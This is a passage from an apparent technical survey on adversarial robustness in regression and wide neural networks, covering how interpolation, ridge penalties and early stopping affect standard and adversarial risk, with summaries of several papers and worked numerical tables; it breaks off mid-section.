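Hao and Zhang prove that, if the variances and the true weights both decline slowly enough, no ridge penalty can keep the adversarial risk bounded and also keep the standard risk within a constant factor of the interpolator's. They summarise this by saying that the two risks cannot both be small, but they are judging the standard risk relative to the interpolator's. Since the interpolator's standard risk approaches zero, a model can do far worse by comparison and still be accurate.

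In their first example, robustness slows learning, but the model still becomes accurate. The noise variance is n^(−1/4), and a short calculation with their bounds shows that a penalty of λ = n^(−3/8) keeps the weights bounded while the standard risk tends to zero more slowly than the interpolator's. Gradient flow stopped at t = 1/λ also keeps the weights bounded, by the earlier comparison with ridge regression.

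The divergence requires noise. Without noise, the interpolating weights are the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs, and a projection is never longer than the original vector. Hao and Zhang conclude that the noiseless interpolator is robust.

### Too few examples can do harm without any noise

The results of Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, are compatible with Hao and Zhang's, although their conclusions look opposite. Hao and Zhang ask whether the risk stays bounded, while Donhauser and colleagues ask whether another model would do better. Donhauser and colleagues study regression with exact labels, Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in every direction, and more dimensions than examples.

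In their attacks, the perturbation still has a limited Euclidean length, but it must also be perpendicular to the true weights, so it can never change the right answer. The true model therefore has zero adversarial risk. An attacker can exploit only the part of a model's weights that is perpendicular to the true weights.

Let the true weights have length 1. Call p the parallel error, the amount by which the model falls short along the true direction, and q the orthogonal error, the length of the part of its weights perpendicular to that direction. Then, with c ≈ 0.798 as before,

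R_std = p² + q²

R_adv = p² + (1 + r²)q² + 2c·r·q·√(p² + q²)

Standard risk weights the two errors equally. The attack adds two terms, and both vanish if q is zero.

An orthogonal error can arise from exact labels because the training inputs don't span the whole space. With four dimensions per example, the projection of the true weights keeps only a quarter of their length along the true direction, so p = 0.75. It also points partly the wrong way, with q = 0.43. A ridge penalty shrinks the weights, which makes p larger and q smaller. The formulas of Donhauser and colleagues give these values for large samples:

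| Model (4 dimensions per example) | p | q | Standard risk | Adversarial risk (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator, λ → 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge, λ = 3.5 | 0.875 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Always output 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty cuts q almost in half and raises p by only a sixth. But p is the larger error, so p² rises by more than q² falls, and standard risk is lowest with no penalty. The attack adds enough weight to q to make a positive penalty best. Donhauser and colleagues find that the best penalty grows with the number of dimensions per example, and their simulations with 1,000 examples closely match the formulas.

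The last row of the table shows that, under this attack, the interpolator is worse than a model that has learned nothing, and the best ridge model is only slightly better. With two dimensions per example, the models are more useful, but the ridge penalty lowers adversarial risk only from 0.77 to 0.75. With eleven or more dimensions per example, no ridge or early-stopped model can beat always predicting 0 at this attack radius, because every combination of the training inputs points too far from the true direction. So the theorem shows that interpolation is harmful here, but a less fitted model may be more robust mainly because its predictions are closer to 0.

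Donhauser and colleagues extend this result to early stopping because it resembles ridge regression, but leave a formal proof to future work. For linear regression, the proof is short. Let s be the smallest non-zero variance in the training sample. Without noise, standard risk falls throughout training and approaches its final value at the rate e^(−2ts). The orthogonal error q approaches its final value from below at the slower rate e^(−ts). Late in training, standard risk has almost stopped falling while q is still growing, so adversarial risk must be rising. This holds at every attack radius above zero, so t_adv is finite while t_std is infinite.

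With unlimited data and no noise, stopping early helped only against a strong attack. Here it also helps against a weak one, because even long training can't recover the weights in directions that the examples don't cover. Missing data therefore have the same effect as label noise did in the earlier example with equal variances.

### Classifiers that fit every label

A linear classifier can fit every training example even when an attacker perturbs the examples during training. Donhauser and colleagues trained one this way, using logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 8,000 features each. Only one feature determined the class, and the attacker could change each feature by up to 0.1.

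After enough steps, the classifier gets every perturbed training example right. Gradient descent then keeps increasing the margin of the hardest examples, which is their distance from the decision boundary. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that it does this by spreading weight over thousands of irrelevant features. In their simulations, the ℓ1 norm of the weights rises relative to the Euclidean norm, and an ℓ∞ attacker exploits this ratio. Stopping early gave clearly lower test error than running all 500,000 steps, both on clean data and under attack.

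Perturbations of this size push about 8% of the training examples across the true class boundary, so the training data are effectively noisy even though the original labels are exact. To check whether this explained the result, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with perturbations that could not cross the boundary. The less regularised classifier was still worse. They also found that flipping enough training labels to make a perfect fit impossible lowered the error under attack, though a well-chosen ridge penalty lowered it further. This is fairly direct evidence that the perfect fit itself harms robustness. They see a similar pattern in small networks trained on cleaned images of digits.

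Since clean error also rises late in training in the logistic experiment, it shows that stopping beats convergence but not which optimum comes first.

Fitting the training data exactly doesn't always harm robustness. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) study two clusters of examples with centres at μ and −μ, where some labels are wrong. They prove that a linear classifier trained against moderate perturbations can fit all the wrong labels and still have clean and adversarial error rates close to the share of wrong labels, the lowest rate possible. Their bounds improve as training continues, so the bounds give no reason to stop early in this setting.

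The result depends on how far apart the clusters are. For Euclidean attacks, the bound on adversarial error depends on how far ‖μ‖²/√d exceeds the attack radius, up to constants, where d is the number of features. If the distance between the clusters grows faster than the fourth root of d, this gap widens without limit, and the memorised labels cannot bring the decision boundary within the attacker's reach. The training method may also matter. Chen and colleagues cite *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) for the finding that ordinarily trained classifiers are unlikely to be robust if they interpolate noisy labels. Chen and colleagues also measure error rates, which depend only on the direction of the weights, whereas Hao and Zhang's risk diverges because of the weights' length.

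### A limit for every interpolating method

The results on linear regression concern only the interpolator that gradient descent finds. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that for a broad class of problems, no interpolator is robust. They assume that the inputs fill a d-dimensional unit cube without gaps, that the true function has smoothness β (a larger β means a smoother function), and that the label noise is Gaussian. They consider every estimator, however it is computed, whose output at each training input is within δ of the label, so δ = 0 means an exact fit.

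For the best such estimator, facing the hardest function of the given smoothness, the adversarial risk is of the order

r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + E[ max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ]

Here ξᵢ is the noise in the i-th label, the maximum runs over the training inputs within r of the test input, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The term with r to a power reflects how much the true function can vary within the attacker's reach, and the term with n to a power is the usual error from learning from n examples. Both terms also apply to estimators that don't interpolate, but the noise term is added by interpolation.

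No estimator that fits every label to within δ can avoid the noise term. Suppose the true function is 0 everywhere, so that each label is pure noise ξᵢ. The model's output at the i-th training input then has size at least |ξᵢ| − δ, and all of it is error. An attacker can move the test input to whichever training input within reach has the largest error. The model with spikes shows that an interpolator need not do worse than this. Peng and Yang prove that smooth functions can also match this limit if they follow a good estimator everywhere except very close to the training inputs.

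How much the noise term matters depends on δ:

- If δ is at least a suitable multiple of √(log n), interpolation costs nothing. The largest of n Gaussian noise terms is about σ√(2 log n), so this tolerance lets the model ignore practically all the noise.
- If δ grows more slowly, like a smaller power of log n, and r is at least n^(−1/d), roughly the spacing between training inputs, the risk falls more slowly than any power of n.
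- If δ stays below a fixed multiple of σ, the risk at that radius does not fall to zero at all. At slightly larger radii it grows without limit, and a model that always outputs 0 does better.

Peng and Yang call one consequence the curse of sample size. At a fixed attack radius, more data never hurt the best ordinary estimator, but when the model interpolates, they put more noisy labels within the attacker's reach. In a simulation with one input and an attack radius of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples lowered the adversarial risk of local polynomial regression, which smooths over the noise, from 0.19 to 0.12. It raised the risk of an interpolating version, whose weighting forces the curve through every label, from 1.23 to 2.25.

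They also compared six methods on 80 noisy examples of the curve x³ − x. The medians over 100 runs were:

| Method | No attack | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, moved to within 0.91 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, moved to within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Interpolating local polynomial | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
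| Interpolating neural network with the smallest weights | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The top three rows have the same standard risk because these models differ only at the training inputs. Under attack, the risk rises as the fit gets closer. The neural network is the least robust, but it also predicts badly without an attack, so its overfitting isn't benign.

Peng and Yang conclude that deep networks which nearly interpolate are fundamentally unable to resist attacks. For images, this conclusion goes further than the theorem supports. The critical radius n^(−1/d) grows quickly with dimension. For 10,000 examples, it is 0.0001 in one dimension and 0.4 in ten. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each, which gives a radius of 0.996 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Typical attacks change each value by only about 0.03. At that smaller radius the noise term is practically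 zero, so the theorem doesn't show that interpolation makes a network less robust. However, real images occupy only a thin part of the cube of possible pixel values, where neighbours could be much closer together, and how strongly the argument applies there is an open question.

### From a bad endpoint to a stopping time

When labels are noisy, these theorems give a reason to stop before the model memorises the noise. Ordinary early stopping often does that already. In the example with 10,000 minor features, gradient flow learns the main weight at rate 1 but memorises the noise at rate 0.01. Standard risk is lowest at t_std ≈ 4.6, and adversarial risk at r = 0.1 is lowest at t_adv ≈ 3.5.

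Adversarial risk reaches its minimum (at t_adv) before standard risk does (at t_std), as it must for a Euclidean attack on a linear model with Gaussian inputs. But adversarial risk is about 1.2 at convergence, 0.036 at t_std and 0.034 at t_adv, so choosing the stopping time to minimize standard risk alone gives nearly all the benefit. Stopping earlier, at t_adv, lowers overall risk only if more than about a quarter of inputs are attacked.

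When overfitting is benign, the standard optimum is hard to find. In this example, standard risk is 0.01 at t_std and 0.02 at convergence, so the error measured against held-out labels with noise of variance 1 is 1.01 at t_std and 1.02 at convergence. A practitioner could easily miss this difference, or decide it isn't worth acting on, and keep training until the model's adversarial risk is more than thirty times as high.

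Peng and Yang also tracked standard and adversarial error while training a network with three hidden layers to predict cars' fuel economy from their weight and horsepower. They used 300 cars for training and 92 for testing, over 100 random splits. Median standard error was lowest after 30 passes through the data (epochs), and median adversarial error was lowest after 20, at both attack radii they tried. This is direct evidence that adversarial error can reach its minimum before standard error in a real network, but it comes from one small dataset with two input features, and no theorem yet accounts for the result.

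With two features, standard error rose by only 14% from epoch 30 to epoch 1,000, from 0.595 to 0.681, while adversarial error at r = 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. All of this increase in adversarial error came after standard error had reached its minimum, so stopping at epoch 30 would have avoided most of the damage. Adversarial error grew less sharply with all the predictors included, which is consistent with the theory's prediction that interpolation does less harm in higher dimensions.

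## What has been proved for very wide neural networks?

A very wide network that stops training at a suitable time is as robust to Euclidean attacks as any method can be, up to a constant factor. If it trains almost to convergence on noisy labels, its adversarial risk grows with the amount of data. These two theorems support stopping early rather than training to convergence, but they don't show that adversarial risk reaches its minimum before standard risk does, because the proof uses a stopping time that earlier work had already prescribed for clean inputs.

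### Why a very wide network trains like a linear model

The output f(x; θ) of a network is a complicated function of its weights θ, but for small changes in the weights it is nearly linear:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

As long as the weights stay close to their initial values θ₀, training the network amounts to linear regression. The features of an input x are then ∇f(x; θ₀), the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, which has one number per weight. In a very wide network the weights stay close to θ₀ because so many neurons contribute to the output that a tiny change in each is enough to fit the data. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, show that this linear approximation becomes exact as the width goes to infinity. They also find that it closely predicts the behaviour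 of networks of practical size.

Linear regression uses the features only through their inner products. For a network, these inner products define the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The kernel measures how much a training step that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x. Jacot and colleagues prove that, as the width grows, K approaches a fixed function that doesn't depend on the random initial weights and doesn't change during training. With squared loss, n training inputs X, labels Y and an initial output of zero, gradient flow then has an explicit solution:

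f_t(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−tK(X, X)/n)) Y

As t goes to infinity, the exponential vanishes and the function fits every training label exactly. This limit has the smallest kernel norm of any function that does so, where the kernel norm is the length of the weight change needed to produce the function. It corresponds to the smallest interpolating weight vector in linear regression.

An attacker searches for the nearby input where the network does worst, so this approximation has to be guaranteed for all inputs at once, not just for each input separately. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions*, prove that the gap between the network and the formula shrinks as the width m grows, uniformly over all times and all inputs in a bounded region. Their bound falls only like m^(−1/12), so halving it takes a network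 about 4,000 times as wide. The experiments of Lee and colleagues suggest that the actual gap may be much smaller.

### Smooth patterns first

In linear regression, gradient flow learns the high-variance directions of the data first. In a wide network, the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the input space, take the place of those directions. By time t, the network has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−tμ) of a pattern with eigenvalue μ.

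Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern, which is nearly constant across the images, is therefore 95% learned by t ≈ 66, while the other two reach that point at t ≈ 2,800 and 3,800. They see this as a reason to stop early, since patterns with small eigenvalues tend to be noisier.

Li and colleagues prove that for a wide range of distributions of inputs with d features, the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−(d+1)/d). The eigenvalues therefore fall more slowly as d grows, like 1/k² with one feature but only like k^(−1.1) with ten. Patterns with small eigenvalues vary rapidly from one input to the next, so an attacker can exploit them with a small perturbation. This suggests that stopping early should help against attacks, but it doesn't determine when to stop.

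### The lowest risk that any method can guarantee

Hou and colleagues first work out how well any method could do. In their model, the inputs fill the d-dimensional unit cube, with no region much more or less crowded than another, and the labels are f₀(x) plus random noise. The attacker can move a test input by a Euclidean distance of up to r within the cube. The true function f₀ has Sobolev smoothness s, which for a whole number s means that its derivatives up to order s have a finite mean square. (From here on, s measures smoothness and not variance.)

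They prove that the best possible method, facing the hardest function of this smoothness, has an adversarial risk of the order

r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Statisticians call this the minimax rate. Peng and Yang proved a limit for interpolating methods that has terms of the same form, plus a third term from fitting the noise. More data can't reduce the first term, which is the effect of the attack. Moving an input by r typically changes a smooth function by an amount proportional to r, so even a perfect copy of f₀ makes an error of that size. A model whose output varied much less would be a poor copy of f₀.

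Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, had proved a rate of the same form for a related class of smooth functions and a wide range of attacks. They point out that this rate implies a critical radius below which an attack doesn't change the order of the risk. For d = 10, s = 5.5 and n = 1,000, the second term is about 0.027, which r² reaches at r ≈ 0.16. If we ignore the unknown constants, attacks weaker than that add less to the risk than the shortage of data does.

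### A stopping time that reaches the optimal rate

Hou and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network reaches the minimax rate if s > d/2 and training stops at

t* = n^((d+1)/(2s+d))

In the example with ten features, t* is about 37.

The proof bounds the adversarial risk by twice the standard risk plus twice the average squared change in the network's output when the attacker moves the input. For the standard risk, it uses an earlier result by Li and colleagues that a network stopped at t* attains the best possible rate on clean inputs.

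With one feature, the learned function's output can change between x and a point within r of it by at most the integral of the absolute slope between them. The square of this change is at most r times the integral of the squared slope from x − r to x + r. Averaging over x gives the squared slope at each point a weight of at most 2r, so the average squared change is at most about 2r² times the integral of the squared slope over the whole range. With more features, a function can have a tall, narrow peak without a large mean squared slope. The assumption s > d/2 rules this out, but it is demanding, since with ten features f₀ must have more than five derivatives.

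The last step is to show that the learned function doesn't become steeper as the sample size n grows. The Sobolev norm adds up the size of a function and its derivatives. A known result on gradient flow implies that the norm's expected value at t* stays below a constant that doesn't depend on n. The attack then adds at most a constant times r² (or r^(2s) when s < 1) to the error, which matches the first term of the minimax rate.

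Li and colleagues also bounded the stopped network's largest error at any input, which directly limits adversarial risk. But their bound on the squared error shrinks like n^(−(2s−d−1)/(2s+d)), and in the example this exponent is zero, so the bound does not improve with more data. Hou and colleagues average over test inputs instead and get the optimal rate even in this example.

### Why the theorem does not separate the two optima

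The stopping time t* depends on the sample size, the smoothness and the number of features, but not on the attack radius. Li and colleagues express smoothness in different units, but after conversion their stopping time for clean inputs is exactly the same. Stopping at t* is therefore good for both clean and adversarial risk, and the theorem gives no reason to stop earlier because of an attacker.

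The theorem also doesn't show that the two optimal stopping times coincide. A rate ignores constant factors, so stopping at t*/2 or 2t* would attain the same rate. In the equal-variance example from linear regression, the two optimal times were 1.61 and 0.87, which are equivalent in a theorem about rates.

Under a strong attack, the range of acceptable stopping times is even wider. At r = 0.3 in the ten-feature example, the attack term is 0.09. If all constants equal 1, the error from the part of f₀ not yet learned is about 1/t, so it falls below 0.09 at t ≈ 11. Any stopping time between 11 and 37 gives a risk of the same order.

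Other methods do have to account for the attacker. Peng and Yang's 2025 estimator fits separate polynomials in small regions of the input space, whose size must change when the attack is strong. For functions with s ≤ d/2, which the theorem on early stopping excludes, Hou and colleagues reach the minimax rate by removing all frequencies above 1/r from the fitted function. They also construct a function at the boundary, s = d/2, for which no method that ignores r can attain the rate at every radius. This function rises to infinity at one point, so an accurate model needs an ever higher peak there as the amount of data grows, and the attacker can push nearby inputs towards that peak.

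The ordering argument for linear regression doesn't carry over to networks either. It relied on Gaussian errors and on the attacker's reach never shrinking during training. The network's kernel norm does grow throughout training, and the reach would be proportional to that norm if an attacker could perturb the features ∇f(x) directly, by up to a fixed Euclidean distance. But a real attacker perturbs x, and the norm then gives only an upper limit on the change in output, so the reach could shrink even as the norm grows.

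A proof might instead show that the gap between adversarial and standard risk is still growing at t_std. Stopping slightly earlier would then lower adversarial risk, as in linear regression. A rough calculation with one feature suggests that this is likely. When eigenvalues fall like 1/k², the label noise learned by time t adds an amount proportional to √t to the mean squared error and an amount proportional to t^(3/2) to the mean squared slope. Training four times as long therefore doubles the noise's contribution to the error and multiplies its contribution to the slope by eight. However, the calculation leaves out the part of f₀ that the network hasn't yet learned, which also affects the gap. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to contain this proof.

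### What happens after very long training

Hou and colleagues prove that if training continues until the network fits noisy labels exactly, its adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(n·r^d). Up to a constant, n·r^d is the number of training inputs within the attacker's reach. As in the limit for interpolating methods, the attacker exploits the largest label noise among those inputs, and the proof assumes only that the network fits the labels exactly.

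The bound grows slowly. With one feature and r = 0.05, the logarithm is 3.9 for 1,000 examples and 10.8 for a million.

Hou and colleagues then extend the bound from the end of training to every time later than n^(1+6/d). The exponent comes from the distance between the two closest training inputs. When their labels differ, fitting both requires a very steep function, which the network learns last. They prove that the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix K(X, X) is proportional to this distance. Among n random points the distance is typically about n^(−2/d), so fitting both labels takes a time of roughly n^(1+2/d). The larger exponent in the theorem leaves a margin for unusually close pairs.

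For 1,000 examples, and with s = (d+1)/2, the smoothness that matches the kernel, the formulas give:

| Features d | Optimal-rate stopping time t* | Late-training bound starts at | Bound is positive only for r above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10²¹ | 0.001 |
| 5 | 43 | 4 million | 0.25 |
| 10 | 37 | 63,000 | 0.50 |

With one feature, the bound covers even weak attacks, but only after an impractically long training time. With ten features, it applies much earlier in training but covers only huge perturbations. At r = 0.5, the attacker can move an input from the centre of the cube to the middle of any face. The proof considers only test inputs at least r from every face, and there are none at that radius, so the theorem has no practical content for 1,000 examples with ten features. With ten features and r = 0.1, the logarithm becomes positive only above ten billion examples.

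Neither theorem covers the period between t* and the start of the late-training bound, which is when a practitioner would have to decide whether to stop. With enough data, adversarial risk must rise at some point in this period, but the theorems don't determine when. The typical time for fitting the closest pair, about 4,000 in the ten-feature case, is much earlier than 63,000, and the model fits most of the noise even earlier.

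Li and colleagues prove that when an ordinary wide network is trained to convergence on noisy labels, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, its standard risk falls more slowly than any negative power of the sample size n. This overfitting isn't benign, so there is reason to stop early even without an attacker.

Hou and colleagues also consider a modified kernel, adapted from a 2023 paper by Haas and colleagues, for which overfitting is benign. It adds a small, very narrow bump to the NTK, so the model can fit the noise with thin spikes around the training inputs. At convergence, the model's standard risk tends to zero as the number of training examples grows, but its adversarial risk still grows at least as fast as log(n·r^d). This result leaves open which risk reaches its minimum first during training, because standard risk at convergence can tend to zero and still be higher than it was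 earlier in training.

### Experiments with wide networks

Hou and colleagues evaluated the exact NTK formula over training time on three regression problems. In the first, the true function was a sine wave of a single feature. In the second, it was a sine wave of the average of five features. Both had label noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The third used ten measurements from real diabetes patients, such as age and blood pressure, to predict how far the disease had progressed. The attack radii were 0, 0.02 and 0.05.

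In all three problems, risk first fell and then rose. It rose sharply in the one-feature problem and levelled off above its minimum in the other two. Hou and colleagues interpret the rise as confirming their late-training bound. That interpretation is hard to defend with five features, because n·r^d is only about 0.0001 at r = 0.05 with 400 examples. An attacker therefore almost never has a training input within reach, and the bound is far below zero. Standard risk, at r = 0, also rose late in training, so ordinary overfitting could explain much of the increase.

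These experiments compare attack radii on the same training path, so they could in principle show whether the best stopping time is earlier for stronger attacks. But Hou and colleagues discuss only the U shape that the risk curves share and don't compare the times at which risk was lowest. The experiments therefore support stopping early over training to convergence, but they don't establish the order of the best stopping times.

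They also trained an actual network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons on ten examples, each with a single feature. Its adversarial risk followed the same U shape. At the best stopping time, the learned function was smooth and close to the true one, but by the end of training it had sharp peaks at the noisy examples.

Smoothing the trained model is an alternative to stopping early. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to many copies of the test input, then combines the model's outputs after discarding the most extreme ones. Smoothing kept adversarial risk stable for almost a million training steps on the one-feature problem, but it performed poorly on the five-feature and diabetes data.

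### What the theory leaves out

The NTK describes a network whose features never change, but *Supporting Evidence for the Adaptive Feature Program across Diverse Models* (2025) stresses that real, finite-width networks develop new features as they train. Even a fairly wide network departs from the theory. When Jacot and colleagues trained networks for 200 steps, the kernel stayed almost fixed at a width of 10,000 but grew noticeably at a width of 500. A larger kernel speeds up learning, so a narrower network may reach a given stage of training earlier than the formula predicts. Feature learning could also change which patterns the network learns first, in which case t* and the reasoning behind it may not apply.

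The theorems also assume squared loss and noisy labels. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies a classification problem with just two training points, −1 and 1, each with a correct label. In this problem, longer training makes the network more robust. Its margin, the distance an attacker must move a point to change the decision, approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/ln t, so halving the remaining gap means roughly squaring the training time. This doesn't contradict the regression results, because the two correct labels contain no noise to memorise, but it shows that those results can't be extended to classification without further proof.

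Another restriction is that the number of features stays fixed while the number of examples grows. Images have thousands of features, and Hou and colleagues leave open the case in which both numbers grow together. Sabelli follows adversarial risk throughout training as the number of features grows, but for linear models trained adversarially.

Exact risk formulas would be more useful than rates for comparing t_adv with t_std. For clean inputs, *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) uses such formulas to find the best stopping time of gradient flow numerically. In one of its examples, the best time jumps from one finite value to another, and in a second it appears to switch between stopping at a finite time and training to convergence. With exact formulas for adversarial risk as well, one could compute t_adv and t_std for the same network and see how the gap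 between them changes with r.

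## Do networks learn robust features before fragile ones?

Very wide networks seem to learn robust features first on simple image tasks, but other networks learn the fragile features first, and on some data the timing makes no difference. The idea that robust features come first is the usual explanation for why adversarial risk might reach its minimum early, but the best direct test on practical networks counts against it as a general rule.

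### What the hypothesis claims

A feature here is any function of the input that helps predict the class, such as the shape of a cat's ears or a faint texture in its fur that no human would notice. A robust feature still predicts the class after an attacker has perturbed the input, while a non-robust (or fragile) feature predicts it well on clean inputs but fails under attack. Ilyas and colleagues popularized this distinction in 2019, arguing that networks are easy to attack because they rely on features that are predictive but not robust.

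The hypothesis is that training picks up robust features first and non-robust ones later. Suppose robust features alone give 85% accuracy on clean images and 60% under attack, and adding the non-robust ones changes these to 93% and 20%. Clean accuracy would then keep improving after accuracy under attack has peaked, so t_adv would come before t_std. This argument doesn't depend on label noise or memorisation, so it would apply even to a network that never overfits.

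### Spectral bias

The theoretical support for networks learning robust features first comes from spectral bias, the tendency of gradient descent to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. For example, a network with one input feature might learn a wave with a wavelength of 2 and another with a wavelength of 0.04. An attacker who can move the input by 0.01 can reverse the sign of the long wave at only 2% of inputs, but that of the short wave at every input. With one feature, the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) fall like 1/k², where k is the frequency. The short wave has 50 times the frequency of the long one, so a very wide network takes about 2,500 times as long to learn it.

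Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, checked whether the same pattern holds for images. They split the fully trained prediction of an infinitely wide network into one part for each eigenvector vᵢ of the kernel matrix K(X, X), with eigenvalue λᵢ:

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ K(x, X) vᵢ vᵢᵀ Y

These parts add up to the full prediction, and each can act as a classifier alone. Tsilivis and Kempe measured each part's accuracy on held-out images, first clean and then after an attack aimed at that part alone. The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the full allowed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. They did this for classifying MNIST's ten handwritten digits and for distinguishing cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, using the kernels of several fully connected and convolutional networks.

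The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust on both datasets and for all the kernels. Some of them made visual sense to humans. For one image of a car, the fourth feature seemed to pick up the dominant colour and the fifth the horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the class well on clean images but failed under attack, and these looked like random noise.

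A very wide network learns the parts with the largest eigenvalues first, so it should learn the robust features first. Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer networks of width 1,000 and 10,000 for 100,000 epochs and attacked them along the way, though they didn't track individual features. The loss gradients, which give the direction in which an attacker would change the input, started out coherent and became noisy, and accuracy under attack eventually fell to 0%. This supports stopping before convergence, but it doesn't compare the two best stopping times.

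### Robust features may not add up to a robust classifier

If the hypothesis is right, a network whose training stops early keeps mostly robust features and should resist attacks. Tsilivis and Kempe tested a similar idea. They ranked the features by robustness and built classifiers from progressively more of them, starting with the most robust. When the task was to tell cars from aeroplanes, accuracy under attack was highest with an intermediate number of features. On the ten MNIST digits, every classifier with reasonable clean accuracy was easy to attack. They concluded that the robust features of an ordinary model are probably not enough for robust classification.

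One reason is that an attacker only has to change the sign of the features' combined contribution. Suppose that at some input one feature contributes +1.0 to the correct answer and another contributes −0.9. An attack that lowers each by 0.1 reverses neither feature, but it moves the total from +0.1 to −0.1 and changes the decision. Tsilivis and Kempe also use a weak criterion for robustness. They count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack stays clearly above zero, even when guessing would do better.

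Their classifiers differ slightly from those that early stopping produces, because their features were chosen by robustness, whereas gradient descent selects features by eigenvalue. Choosing by robustness should work better, but it still failed on MNIST.

Practical networks may not learn features in the kernel's order either. When Tsilivis and Kempe trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its kernel changed direction rapidly early in training and then kept growing.

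### A smooth pattern can still be fragile

The argument from spectral bias relies on slowly varying patterns being robust. This is reasonable when the input has one feature, but with thousands of features even a linear function can be very fragile, though it is about the smoothest pattern there is.

Suppose each image belongs to class +1 or −1 and every pixel has noise of standard deviation 1. One strong pixel has a mean of 2 in class +1 and −2 in class −1. The other 10,000 pixels are weak, with means of only 0.03 and −0.03. A classifier that uses only the strong pixel is right 97.7% of the time, and still 97.1% of the time if an attacker can change every pixel by 0.1. A classifier that weights every pixel by its mean is right 99.98% of the time on clean images, but the same attack makes it wrong almost every time because the small changes to the weak pixels add up.

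Gradient descent on a linear model learns the second classifier in its first step, which moves each weight from zero in proportion to the mean of its pixel. With unlimited data and squared loss, the weights then keep growing in the same direction. Every later step leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, so stopping early cannot reduce its error rate under attack.

### A network that learns the non-robust features first

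Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove a similar result for a nonlinear network. In their data model, an image consists of many patches, and each class has one robust and one non-robust feature. Every patch contains one of the two, multiplied by a strength, plus noise. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears. The non-robust feature is about as weak as the noise but appears in many more patches. The attacker can replace a non-robust feature with another class's, but can barely change a robust one.

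The network has two layers and applies the same filters to every patch. Its activation function is a smoothed version of the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The smoothed version is cubic for small positive inputs and linear for larger ones. Early in training, the weight A on the robust feature and the weight B on the non-robust feature therefore grow roughly as

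dA/dt ∝ A² · Σ α³ and dB/dt ∝ B² · Σ β³

where α and β are the strengths of the two features and each sum runs over the patches that contain the feature. Li and Li assume that the second sum is much larger, so that the number of non-robust patches more than makes up for their weakness.

In their simulation, each image has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. Because the weights are squared in the equations, this modest advantage leads to a much larger gap between the weights. If A and B start out equal, A has only about doubled by the time B has grown a hundredfold. At that point the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, so the gradient shrinks towards zero and the robust feature stops growing too.

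Li and Li prove that the trained network classifies almost every clean test image correctly and almost every attacked one incorrectly. A network that relied on the robust features would get both right. Stopping early would not produce such a network, because the non-robust features are learned more strongly than the robust ones throughout training.

Adversarial training on the same data has two phases, and the robust features come second, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. At first the attacks are weak, because the network's gradients are small, and the network learns non-robust features much as it would in standard training. Once it relies on them enough, the attack erases them from the training images, and they stop contributing to the gradient. The attack can't erase the robust features, so these keep growing and eventually dominate. In the simulation, the second phase began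 at around epoch 150 of 1,000. Before then, the network had perfect clean accuracy and zero accuracy under attack, so stopping when clean accuracy levelled off would have produced a completely non-robust network.

Li and Li also ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They made a "non-robust" version of each dataset by generating images that produce the same response in an ordinarily trained network as the originals do, and a "robust" version using an adversarially trained network instead. During standard training, new networks learned to classify the non-robust images much better than the robust ones. This fits the theory, but the test is partly circular, because one would expect an ordinarily trained network to do well on images built to suit another such network, whichever features those images contain.

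### A test with attacks that transfer

An attack designed for one network, the surrogate, often fools another, the target, even if the attacker has never had access to the target. Several groups noticed in 2021 that surrogates work better if their training stops early. Their explanation was that a network relies early in training on robust features, which other networks share, and later on non-robust ones.

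Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested this explanation with modified versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues built. One version contains mostly robust features, and the others contain mostly or only non-robust ones.

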